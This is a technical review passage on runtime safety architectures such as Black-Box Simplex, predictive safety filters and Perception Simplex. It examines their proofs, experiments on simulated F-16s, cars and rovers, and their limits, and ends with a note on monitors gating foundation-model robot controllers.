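Sheikhi and colleagues also tested their design on groups of simulated F-16 aircraft. Each aircraft has 16 state variables and nonlinear equations of motion. The aircraft start evenly spaced on a wide circle, facing the centre, at 807 ft/s. The advanced controller commands each one to fly straight across, so they would all collide in the middle. The system chooses new commands every two seconds.

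The baseline controller comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers computed the best action for each encounter in advance and stored the results in a table of several hundred gigabytes. Other researchers reduced the table and trained neural networks to approximate it. The networks take the relative position of two aircraft as input and output either "no conflict" or a recommended weak or strong turn left or right.

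There are several reasons not to trust this fallback. Nobody proved the original table correct, and the networks only approximate it. The system was designed for two aircraft, so Sheikhi and colleagues had each aircraft run it against every other aircraft. It was also designed for aircraft that start turning at once, whereas an F-16 has to roll first.

To make a plan, the baseline controller simulates all the aircraft and repeatedly queries the networks for advisories until the plan is permanently safe. The module then checks that no aircraft stalls or leaves the model's operating range and that every pair always keeps the required distance. It also checks that, for the last several seconds of the plan, every aircraft's roll angle is below 15 degrees and the distance between every pair is growing.

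The first stored plan is for all the aircraft to fly in clockwise circles forever. Geometry shows why this is safe. If they all turn in the same way, symmetry keeps them evenly spaced on a ring around the centre, and only the size of the ring changes. With a starting radius of 45,000 ft and a turning radius R, the ring's radius never falls below

√(45,000² + R²) − R.

If the aircraft turn at 3 degrees per second, R is about 15,400 ft and the ring's radius stays above 32,000 ft. Fifteen aircraft would then stay at least 13,000 ft apart.

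This table shows the smallest distance between any two aircraft when the networks fly them directly and when Black-Box Simplex enforces a limit of 1,500 ft.

| Aircraft | Diameter of the starting circle | Networks alone | Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90,000 ft | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 70,000 ft | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 7 | 70,000 ft | 277 ft | limit kept |
| 15 | 90,000 ft | collision | 1,500.5 ft |

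A near mid-air collision means a horizontal distance of less than 500 ft between aircraft. By that definition, the networks alone failed with three, seven and 15 aircraft. With Black-Box Simplex, the group of 15, which has 240 state variables, crossed in a roundabout-like pattern that nobody had programmed. In tests with seven aircraft, the system also kept to separation limits of 1,000 ft and 500 ft. Changing the limit required changing only one number in the module, whereas the original system would have needed a new table and new networks.

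The case with four aircraft is evidence about transparency, because the networks alone were already safe. Under Black-Box Simplex, the aircraft stayed much closer to the advanced controller's straight paths. But this is a single scenario, and part of the difference may come from how ACAS Xu treats uncertainty. Its designers used a method for making decisions when the state is only partly known, which tends to favour wide margins. The module in this study assumes exact information about every aircraft's current and future position, so it can let them pass 1,600 ft apart.

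### Did the aircraft study prove that collisions can't happen?

Sheikhi and colleagues write that the networks "provably prevent collisions". The general theorem has a proof, but it applies to the aircraft only if their decision module rejects every plan that isn't permanently safe. The study doesn't prove that the module does this.

The final condition is one weak point. Growing distances keep growing if all the aircraft fly straight and level at constant speed, but an aircraft with a roll angle of nearly 15 degrees is still turning, by about 0.6 degrees per second at this speed. Suppose two aircraft are flying side by side, 2,000 ft apart, both banked towards each other, with headings that still diverge by 0.5 degrees. The distance has been growing for several seconds, so the plan passes. If they need two seconds to level their wings, each turns by another 0.6 degrees, and their headings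 now converge by 0.7 degrees. They approach each other at about 10 ft per second and would break the 1,500 ft limit in less than a minute. The module would normally have accepted a new plan by then, but the theorem requires the stored plan to be safe without one.

Another problem is numerical error. The module calculates the trajectories with a standard integration method from SciPy, a Python library, at its default accuracy. At each step, the method accepts an estimated error of up to roughly one part in a thousand, which is 45 ft for a position of 45,000 ft. Real errors on such smooth paths are usually far smaller, but the method doesn't guarantee a bound on them, and the run with 15 aircraft met the limit by only half a foot.

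The runs also assume no wind, no other disturbance and a perfect model. The same model checks the plans and moves the simulated aircraft, so the experiments couldn't have revealed an error in it. The limit of 1,500 ft is three times the distance that counts as a near collision, so small errors would be unlikely to cause a crash. The study is good evidence that the method works on a complicated plant, but a full proof for the aircraft would need

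- a last command that levels the wings and holds heading and speed, with a bound on how far the aircraft can turn towards each other while they roll;
- an integration method that gives guaranteed error bounds for every moment of the plan;
- limits on wind and model error, and reachable sets that allow for them.

Computing the reachable sets is the hardest part. Sheikhi and colleagues doubt that Flow*, an existing tool for nonlinear plants, would scale to 240 variables. But once a plan fixes the commands, each aircraft moves independently of the others. Engineers could therefore compute 15 separate sets with 16 variables each and compare them in pairs, though this is still difficult for a nonlinear model.

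The module would also have to be faster. The simulation runs about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft. Flying from the starting circle to the centre takes 56 seconds, so simulating that flight for 15 aircraft one after another takes about 15 seconds, but the module has only two. Running the simulations in parallel would solve this. If checks finished late, the aircraft would only follow their stored plan more often.

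### Other designs that keep a plan in reserve

Model predictive shielding, the method in Bastani's paper, also checks by simulation. Its backup controller consists of a recovery controller, which steers the plant towards a region, and a local controller, which keeps it there. The learned command goes through only if the backup controller could then bring the plant safely into that region within N steps. A check that runs out of time counts as a failure.

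Bastani tested this on a simulated cart that had to move to the right without letting its pole tilt by more than 0.15 radians. The learned controller was trained on 200-step runs and was safe in runs of that length. In 1,000-step runs, its safety score fell to almost zero, while the shielded system stayed safe. With only the local controller as backup, the cart was safe but barely moved, because it could never leave the small region.

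Predictive safety filters use an optimizer instead of a backup controller. In *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018), the optimizer changes an unsafe learned command as little as possible to make it the first step of a safe plan. At step 2 of the rover example in the previous section, the rover was 0.47 m from the wall at 0.8 m/s, and the network commanded it to hold its speed. Black-Box Simplex rejected the plan, and the rover braked at its full 1.6 m/s². A predictive safety filter would have braked at only 0.4 m/s² in that step, which was enough to keep a safe plan available.

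If the optimizer finds no plan, the filter keeps looking for one, a step shorter each time. With a perfect model, a shorter plan always exists, because the filter can use the rest of the last successful plan. When no steps are left, the plant has reached the safe region and the local controller takes over. For uncertain plants, Wabersich and Zeilinger tighten the limits for later steps of the plan so that the plant stays safe with a chosen probability.

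*A Decade of Learning-Based Control* notes that the optimizer has to solve a nonconvex problem when the plant is nonlinear. It can then miss a safe plan that exists, or return one that slightly violates a constraint. If it misses a safe plan, the system can replay the last one. Simulating each plan before using it, as Black-Box Simplex does, would catch constraint violations, so the optimizer would no longer have to be trusted.

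A disturbance larger than the design allows can push the plant to a state from which no safe plan exists. *Predictive control barrier functions* (2021) addresses this case with soft constraints, which the optimizer can violate for a penalty. The method is meant to return the plant to states where the filter works normally, but it can't undo a violation that has already happened.

Researchers have also developed designs of this type for cars. Contingency model predictive control, as Sheikhi and colleagues describe it, optimizes two plans at once, one for normal driving and one for an emergency the designers have identified, such as ice on the road ahead. Both plans start with the same command, so the car can still follow the emergency plan after carrying out that command. In fail-safe motion planning, the car plans around the most likely movements of other vehicles, but it also keeps an emergency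 manoeuvre that reachability analysis has shown to be safe if those vehicles move differently.

All these designs rely on an accurate plant model or known bounds on its errors. The table shows what else must be correct and what the system can do when it has no new plan.

| Design | What else must be correct | If no new plan is available |
|---|---|---|
| Black-Box Simplex | the module, its final condition and the first plan | follow the stored commands |
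| Model predictive shielding | the simulation check, the final region and its local controller | run the backup controller |
| Predictive safety filter | the optimizer's constraints, the final region and its local controller | follow the rest of the last plan, then the local controller |
| Contingency model predictive control | the optimizer's constraints and the choice of emergencies | follow the last emergency plan |
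| Fail-safe trajectories | the limits on what other vehicles can do, and the reachable sets | carry out the last emergency manoeuvre |

For the two car designs, the action in the last column is safe only if the emergency plan ends in a state that stays safe, such as a stop at the side of the road. A car that stops in a traffic lane meets the rover's final condition, but that condition may not be suitable for a motorway.

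Learning the plant model from data weakens the guarantee, and the method still needs a proven region. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) uses a learned statistical model of the plant that estimates its own uncertainty. The guarantee holds with a chosen probability, and it still assumes that the designer supplies a linear backup controller and a region in which that controller can keep the plant.

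### Plans checked on real machines

Sheikhi and colleagues ran all their experiments in simulation, and their robot model leaves out the low-level controllers that a real robot would need. Tests of related designs on real machines give some idea of what would change outside simulation.

In *Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis* (2025), ChatGPT proposes plans for a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, and a filter checks each plan with reachable sets computed from recorded data. This is close to Black-Box Simplex because the language model is a black box that nobody could verify. The system checked three steps ahead and avoided collisions in cases where a method that checked one step ahead sometimes failed. The check took longer with more obstacles and longer plans, and some prompts led the language model to produce no usable plan.

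Such methods can also run fast enough on small onboard hardware. *Onboard Safety Guarantees for Racing Drones* describes a filter that kept a remotely piloted drone inside a permitted area at more than 100 km/h, with all computation on a 10 g microcontroller. The filter uses a backup controller to define a barrier function implicitly, so nobody has to work out the safe region in advance.

Model error may be harder to deal with than speed. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* describes a delivery robot for which predicting one step ahead was enough in simulations that used the same equations as the proof. The paper then used a more detailed simulation that included effects missing from those equations to find how many steps the module should predict, and tests on the real robot confirmed that this number was about right. A Black-Box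 Simplex module depends on its model for the whole length of every plan, so it would need error bounds measured on the real machine before its guarantee applied to that machine.

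## Errors in sensing, the plant model and the computer

All versions of Simplex need accurate state measurements, an accurate plant model, and a computer that runs the decision module on time. *Systemization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of how machines run by software survive faults, notes that Simplex mainly protects against faults in the controller and its firmware. Faults elsewhere can make the plant unsafe even if the fallback and the switching test are correct.

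### Obstacles that a network misses

Suppose the rover uses a neural network to detect obstacles in camera images. If the network misses a box 0.3 m ahead, the decision module calculates the rover's safety margin from the distance to the wall behind the box and lets the rover drive on. The fallback would not help, because it has no information about the box either.

*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) reviews four fatal collisions of cars under automated control. In three, the system failed to detect a truck, a trailer or a crash cushion in the car's path. In the fourth, the system kept changing its classification of a pedestrian and eventually ignored the person. These errors didn't necessarily cause the crashes.

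One design leaves the existing self-driving software in control of the car and adds a safety layer with its own obstacle detector, which uses no machine learning. The safety layer stops the car if this detector finds an obstacle on a collision course and the software's neural networks haven't reported it.

A simple detector is enough because avoiding a collision takes much less information than driving does. The safety layer needs only the distance to an obstacle and the line on the road that the car can't cross without hitting it, not what the obstacle is. Underestimating the distance only slows the car down, but overestimating it can cause a crash, so the guarantee needs a strict limit on overestimates.

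The detector uses data from a LiDAR, which measures distances with laser beams. Several beams point in each direction at different angles below the horizontal. An existing algorithm, Depth Clustering, starts with the lowest beam and computes the slope of the line between each point and the next. The slope is zero on a flat road and 90 degrees on the front of a box. If the slope changes by more than a threshold, such as 10 degrees, the algorithm marks an obstacle.

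Bansal and colleagues prove that the algorithm detects an upright obstacle on flat ground exactly when

- at least two beams hit it, or
- one beam hits it, and the line to that point from the last point on the road is steeper than the threshold.

With two hits, the slope goes from 0 to 90 degrees in at most two changes, so one of them is at least 45 degrees. (The printed theorem measures the slope in the second case from the wrong beam, but the proof uses the right one.)

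For example, a sensor 2 m above the road might have beams at 3.9, 3.6 and 3.3 degrees below the horizontal, with an obstacle 30 m away. The lowest beam hits the road 0.66 m in front of the obstacle, and the other two are 0.11 m and 0.27 m above the road at 30 m. Both of these hit a box 0.3 m tall, so the algorithm detects it. Only the lower one hits a box 0.2 m tall. The slope from the point on the road to the point on the box is then 9.6 degrees, and the algorithm misses the box. If the smaller box is 29.8 m away, the slope is 15 degrees and the algorithm detects it.

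The designer can turn a guaranteed detection distance into a speed limit. If the car detects every relevant obstacle within 30 m, reacts in 0.5 s and brakes at 6 m/s², its speed v must satisfy

0.5v + v²/12 ≤ 30,

which gives about 16 m/s, or 58 km/h.

Bansal and colleagues extend the theorem to sloping obstacles, hills, gaps under obstacles and measurement noise, but it still has three conditions.

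1. The laser light must come back. Fog, smoke, dust and rain can prevent this, as can very reflective, absorbent or transparent surfaces.
2. The obstacle must be wide enough for the beams to hit it. For the sensor in one of their examples, that is 17 cm at its maximum range of 75 m.
3. At least one beam must hit the road in front of the obstacle. The same sensor's nearest point on the road is 6.7 m away, so closer obstacles need additional sensors.

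Bansal and colleagues give a rule of thumb that haze cuts the sensor's range to a tenth and dense fog to a hundredth. The 75 m range would fall to 7.5 m in haze and 0.75 m in dense fog, where the third condition could never hold. The rule probably exaggerates the loss because it accounts only for absorption in the air, although the returning light also weakens as it spreads out. Overestimating the loss would make the car slower but not less safe.

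### Cooperation between the learned and the safe detector

Perception Simplex can only respond with a full stop, and it treats any nearby obstacle as if it were in the car's way. A parked lorry in the next lane can therefore stop the car. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) reduces these stops by letting the two layers exchange information.

When the safety layer finds an obstacle that the driving software missed, it sends the software the obstacle's position and asks for a new plan. If the new plan passes the safety check, the car follows it. Otherwise the safety layer brakes. The paper proves that the chosen action always meets the safety constraints in the current state. As in the original Simplex design, the constraints must also ensure that braking will still work in the next state, but the proof doesn't establish this for the driving software's own actions.

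The safety layer in turn uses the network's estimate of the lane boundaries. It brakes for obstacles in the car's own lane, releases the accelerator for obstacles in neighbouring lanes, and ignores the rest. Safety standards normally forbid a safety layer to use unverified learned outputs, because a mistake in the network could then disable the protection against that mistake. The paper allows the safety layer to use an output if that output and the network's obstacle detection don't depend on each other. It forbids sharing earlier processing steps, such as image preparation, because a single fault there could make both detectors miss the same obstacle.

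With this rule, the car is still safe if obstacle detection fails and lane detection works. If both fail, the risk is higher than in Perception Simplex. Let a be the probability that the lane error alone leads to unsafe driving, b the probability that the missed obstacle does so when nothing corrects it, and c the probability that the lane error misleads the safety layer. The probability of unsafe driving is then

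- a with Perception Simplex,
- a + bc − abc with Synergistic Simplex,
- a + b − ab with no safety layer.

For a = 0.1, b = 0.9 and c = 0.5, these are 10%, 51% and 91%. The extra risk is marginal, as the paper claims, only if lane errors rarely mislead the safety layer. The paper's claim that the design adds no new failure modes isn't quite right. If the lane estimate is wrong, the safety layer may treat an obstacle straight ahead as one in the next lane and only release the accelerator, where Perception Simplex would have stopped. Lane and obstacle errors may also occur together, since the network in the experiments computes both from the same camera and LiDAR data.

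The researchers tested the design in the CARLA driving simulator with a stationary obstacle that the network failed to detect. They simulated the failure by replaying the network's commands from runs without an obstacle. They ran each design ten times per scenario.

| | Network alone | Perception Simplex | Synergistic Simplex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle in the car's lane: runs with a collision | 10 | 0 | 0 |
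| Obstacle near the lane: runs with a collision | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Obstacle near the lane: routes finished | 10 | 1 | 7 |
| Obstacle near the lane: average time for finished routes | 10.5 s | 15.3 s | 15.1 s |

The lane information removed most of the unnecessary stops. In the rest, the lane estimate placed the obstacle slightly inside the car's lane. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, neither safe design finished a route, because a run ended when the car stopped. The network in these tests couldn't accept positions from the safety layer, so the researchers tested replanning separately in another simulator, nuPlan. There the car finished 29 of 39 runs, those in which the planner began to change lanes early enough. No experiment combined the lane information with replanning.

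Both designs guarantee safety only for obstacles that stand still or move away from the car. The guarantee suits a motorway with separated directions better than a junction.

### Keeping the network away from the safe controller

Neural networks usually run on a large operating system such as Linux, which attackers can target and whose timing is hard to predict. If the fallback runs on the same system, a crash or delay can stop both. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, separate the network from the fallback with a hypervisor, a small program that runs directly on the hardware and divides one computer into virtual machines. One virtual machine runs Linux and the network, while the other runs the fallback and the decision module, reads the sensors and drives the motors. The two exchange states and commands through shared memory.

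The researchers tested this on a rotary pendulum, a rod that a motor-driven arm has to keep upright. The fallback is a linear controller with a matrix P, as in the original design. The decision module switches to it when xᵀPx reaches 1 and returns control to the network when xᵀPx is below 0.1, a value they chose by experiment. It also checks that the network's commands arrive on time.

Like the trigger in the continual learning machine, this rule depends only on the current state, so the fallback may take over too late. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee would need a prediction one step ahead. They left this prediction out because computing time was limited and the ellipsoid was much smaller than the true recoverable region. In simulations that varied the model's parameters by 5%, the fallback recovered from every state they sampled on the ellipsoid's boundary.

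Each control step lasts 4 ms. In 10,000 samples, computing xᵀPx took less than half a microsecond, while the full exchange with the network, including the network's computation, took between 0.29 ms and 3.98 ms. The slowest exchange left 0.02 ms to spare. In a longer test, a command could well arrive late, and the decision module would then have to switch to the fallback.

In the second use case, a rover drove through a corridor with a network trained by reinforcement learning. The decision module used only LiDAR distances and defined three zones around the rover. It limited the speed to 1.5 m/s in the outermost zone and 1 m/s in the middle one, and in the innermost it stopped the rover until a person approved a restart. The rover didn't hit the wall when the network commanded it to drive at the wall at about 3 m/s. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the stop came within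 one 100 ms step. The researchers also imitated an attack by doubling the network's speed commands, and the zones kept the rover slow enough to finish safely.

Message round trips between the virtual machines took at most 10 microseconds in more than 99% of 10,000 measurements, so the isolation adds almost no delay. However, it requires trusting the hypervisor and the reduced version of Linux that the rover's safe virtual machine runs to support the sensor and motor software. The researchers found the rover's zone limits by experiment, so it has no proof comparable to the pendulum's.

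### Restarting after a crash

A computer too small to run separate virtual machines can restart itself after a crash. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* describes a design with a watchdog, a hardware timer that restarts the computer if the software stops resetting it, as happens when the operating system hangs. The computer then reloads all its software from read-only memory and reruns any safety task that hadn't finished.

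In each control step, the fallback runs first and places its command in the motor's buffer. The network runs next. The decision module runs last and replaces the fallback's command with the network's if the network's is safe. Because of this order, a crash after the fallback has finished leaves a safe command in place.

Tasks interrupted by a restart have to start again, so both the restart and the repeated work must fit within the deadlines. In one example from the paper, three tasks always finish on time without restarts, but a single restart makes one of them late, even if the restart itself takes no time.

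Larger computers may take longer to restart than one control step, and the motors meanwhile hold their last command. Jagtap, Abdi and colleagues (2018), in *Software Fault Tolerance for Cyber-Physical Systems via Full System Restart*, include this in the switching test. Let τ be the control step and r the restart time. The network's command goes through only if, with the command held constant,

- the plant is in the recoverable region after τ, in case nothing fails,
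- it is also in the region after τ + r, in case the computer restarts,
- it is safe at every moment in between.

The fallback's commands must meet the same conditions. Suppose the rover's computer takes 0.4 s to restart and the network proposes to hold the speed at 0.8 m/s. If the computer restarted, the rover would travel 0.4 m before it could brake and another 0.41 m before it stopped. The command is safe only if the wall is at least 0.81 m away. If the computer never crashed, 0.49 m would be enough.

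A longer restart shrinks the recoverable region, and for some plants no region remains. An inverted pendulum can tolerate only a short restart, because a one-metre rod that starts at rest with a slight tilt tilts more than ten times as far after a second without control. Jagtap and colleagues tested their design on an inverted pendulum and a laboratory helicopter by injecting faults.

Both restart designs assume that a fault only stops the fallback and the decision module from giving an output. The watchdog wouldn't detect a fault that changed their calculations. Jagtap and colleagues' design also requires the computer to run briefly without a fault after each restart, so that the fallback can issue at least one command. Running the fallback on a separate board avoids the restart problem but requires extra hardware. Jagtap and colleagues warn that processor cores on one chip often share power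 and clock settings, so a fault in one core can affect the others.

### A plant that changes

The remaining assumption, that the model describes the plant, no longer holds after a physical failure. *L1Simplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2013) addresses such failures with the adaptive fallback mentioned earlier. The fallback predicts the next state, compares the prediction with the measurement, and works out what extra force would explain the difference. It then adds a filtered correction to its command.

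Suppose the rover's brakes have worn to half their strength. The controller commands 0.8 m/s² of braking, which should slow the rover by 0.08 m/s in one step, but the rover slows by only 0.04 m/s. The controller can calculate from this that half the braking is missing and command 1.6 m/s² to get 0.8 m/s².

If the rover needs its full 1.6 m/s² of braking, however, the controller cannot compensate for the worn brakes by commanding harder braking. The braking distance has doubled, so the decision module's limit at top speed would have to rise from 0.41 m to 0.61 m. At that speed, a rover that is 0.45 m from a wall when its brakes wear out can no longer keep the required gap. The designer therefore has to compute the recoverable region in advance using the weaker brakes.

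RSimplex, the 2018 successor, adds a robust fallback for nonlinear model errors and a monitor that tracks the uncertainty. Wang and colleagues claim only that it handles "a class of software and physical failures". SL1-Simplex, which Bansal and colleagues list among the later variants, regulates the speed of self-driving cars in unforeseen conditions.

A bounded model error enters the switching test as a margin. For a linear plant, measure the distance from balance as |x| = √(xᵀPx), so that the recoverable ellipsoid is |x| ≤ 1. Suppose the fallback shrinks this distance to at most ρ times its value in each step, and the error or disturbance adds at most δ. The fallback keeps the plant in the ellipsoid if

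ρ + δ ≤ 1.

The network's command passes if the predicted next state x̂ satisfies |x̂| + δ ≤ 1. With ρ = 0.95 and δ = 0.03, the first condition holds, and the test blocks any command for which |x̂| exceeds 0.97. With δ = 0.06, the first condition fails. The fallback could then let |x| exceed 1, and the designer would need a stronger fallback or a smaller δ. The barrier test for inexact models and the zonotope checks in Black-Box Simplex use margins for the same reason.

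If a disturbance exceeds δ, the proof doesn't cover that step. A gust can push the plant out of the ellipsoid just after a command has passed the test, and the fallback may then fail to recover it. But if the next measurement shows that the plant is still in the ellipsoid, the induction can start again from there, provided that later disturbances stay within the bound.

A decision module can check the bound δ by comparing each measured state with its prediction. If they differ by more than δ, the bound has failed, and the module can switch to the fallback or slow the plant down. This check detects a violation only after the disturbance has acted, so it can't replace a correct bound.

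### Controllers built on foundation models

Foundation models are large networks trained on broad collections of data, such as language models and models that turn images and instructions into robot actions. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a research agenda for using them in vehicles, drones and robots. It reports no experiments.

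The agenda places a Simplex layer between the foundation model and the machine. The model proposes actions, and a monitor decides whether they take effect. If an action would break a safety constraint, the layer can block or change it. If the conditions under which the model is reliable no longer hold, a verified controller takes over, for example to brake or make a drone hover. Zheng and colleagues also want the system to turn the output of its perception networks into an explicit list of objects and relations, so that the monitor can check rules about them.

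The Simplex induction covers any command, including one from a foundation model. A plan such as "drive to the loading bay and turn left" must be converted into speeds and steering angles before a robot can carry it out, and a decision module can check these like any other command. A slow model reduces performance but not safety, as with any late command.

The set of unsafe states is harder to carry over. For the rover, the designer writes it as a minimum distance. An instruction such as "land somewhere safe" depends on whether what is below is a roof, a road or a crowd, which no simple formula describes. Engineers can still enforce the limits they can write down, such as a minimum height or a forbidden area, but the guarantee covers only those limits. Zheng and colleagues suggest that foundation models could draft formal rules from regulations and accident reports, with independent tools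 and people checking the drafts, though a rule can pass a consistency check and still leave out an important exception.

The monitor also depends on the perception system's list of objects. If the list omits a pedestrian, the vehicle can hit the pedestrian even if the monitor's logic is correct. Perception Simplex addresses this problem for stationary obstacles, where a detector only has to establish that something is there. Nobody has an equivalent proof for recognising a safe landing site. The agenda proposes attaching an uncertainty estimate to each object and using tests to set the thresholds at which the monitor steps in, but it states that such thresholds aren't formal guarantees.

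The fallback may also need to be redesigned. Stopping is safe for a rover in a corridor, but a robot that stops halfway through pouring hot water may make things worse. For a controller that carries out long plans, the recoverable region has to account for what the robot is holding and what it has already done, and each stage of the plan needs its own safe way to stop.
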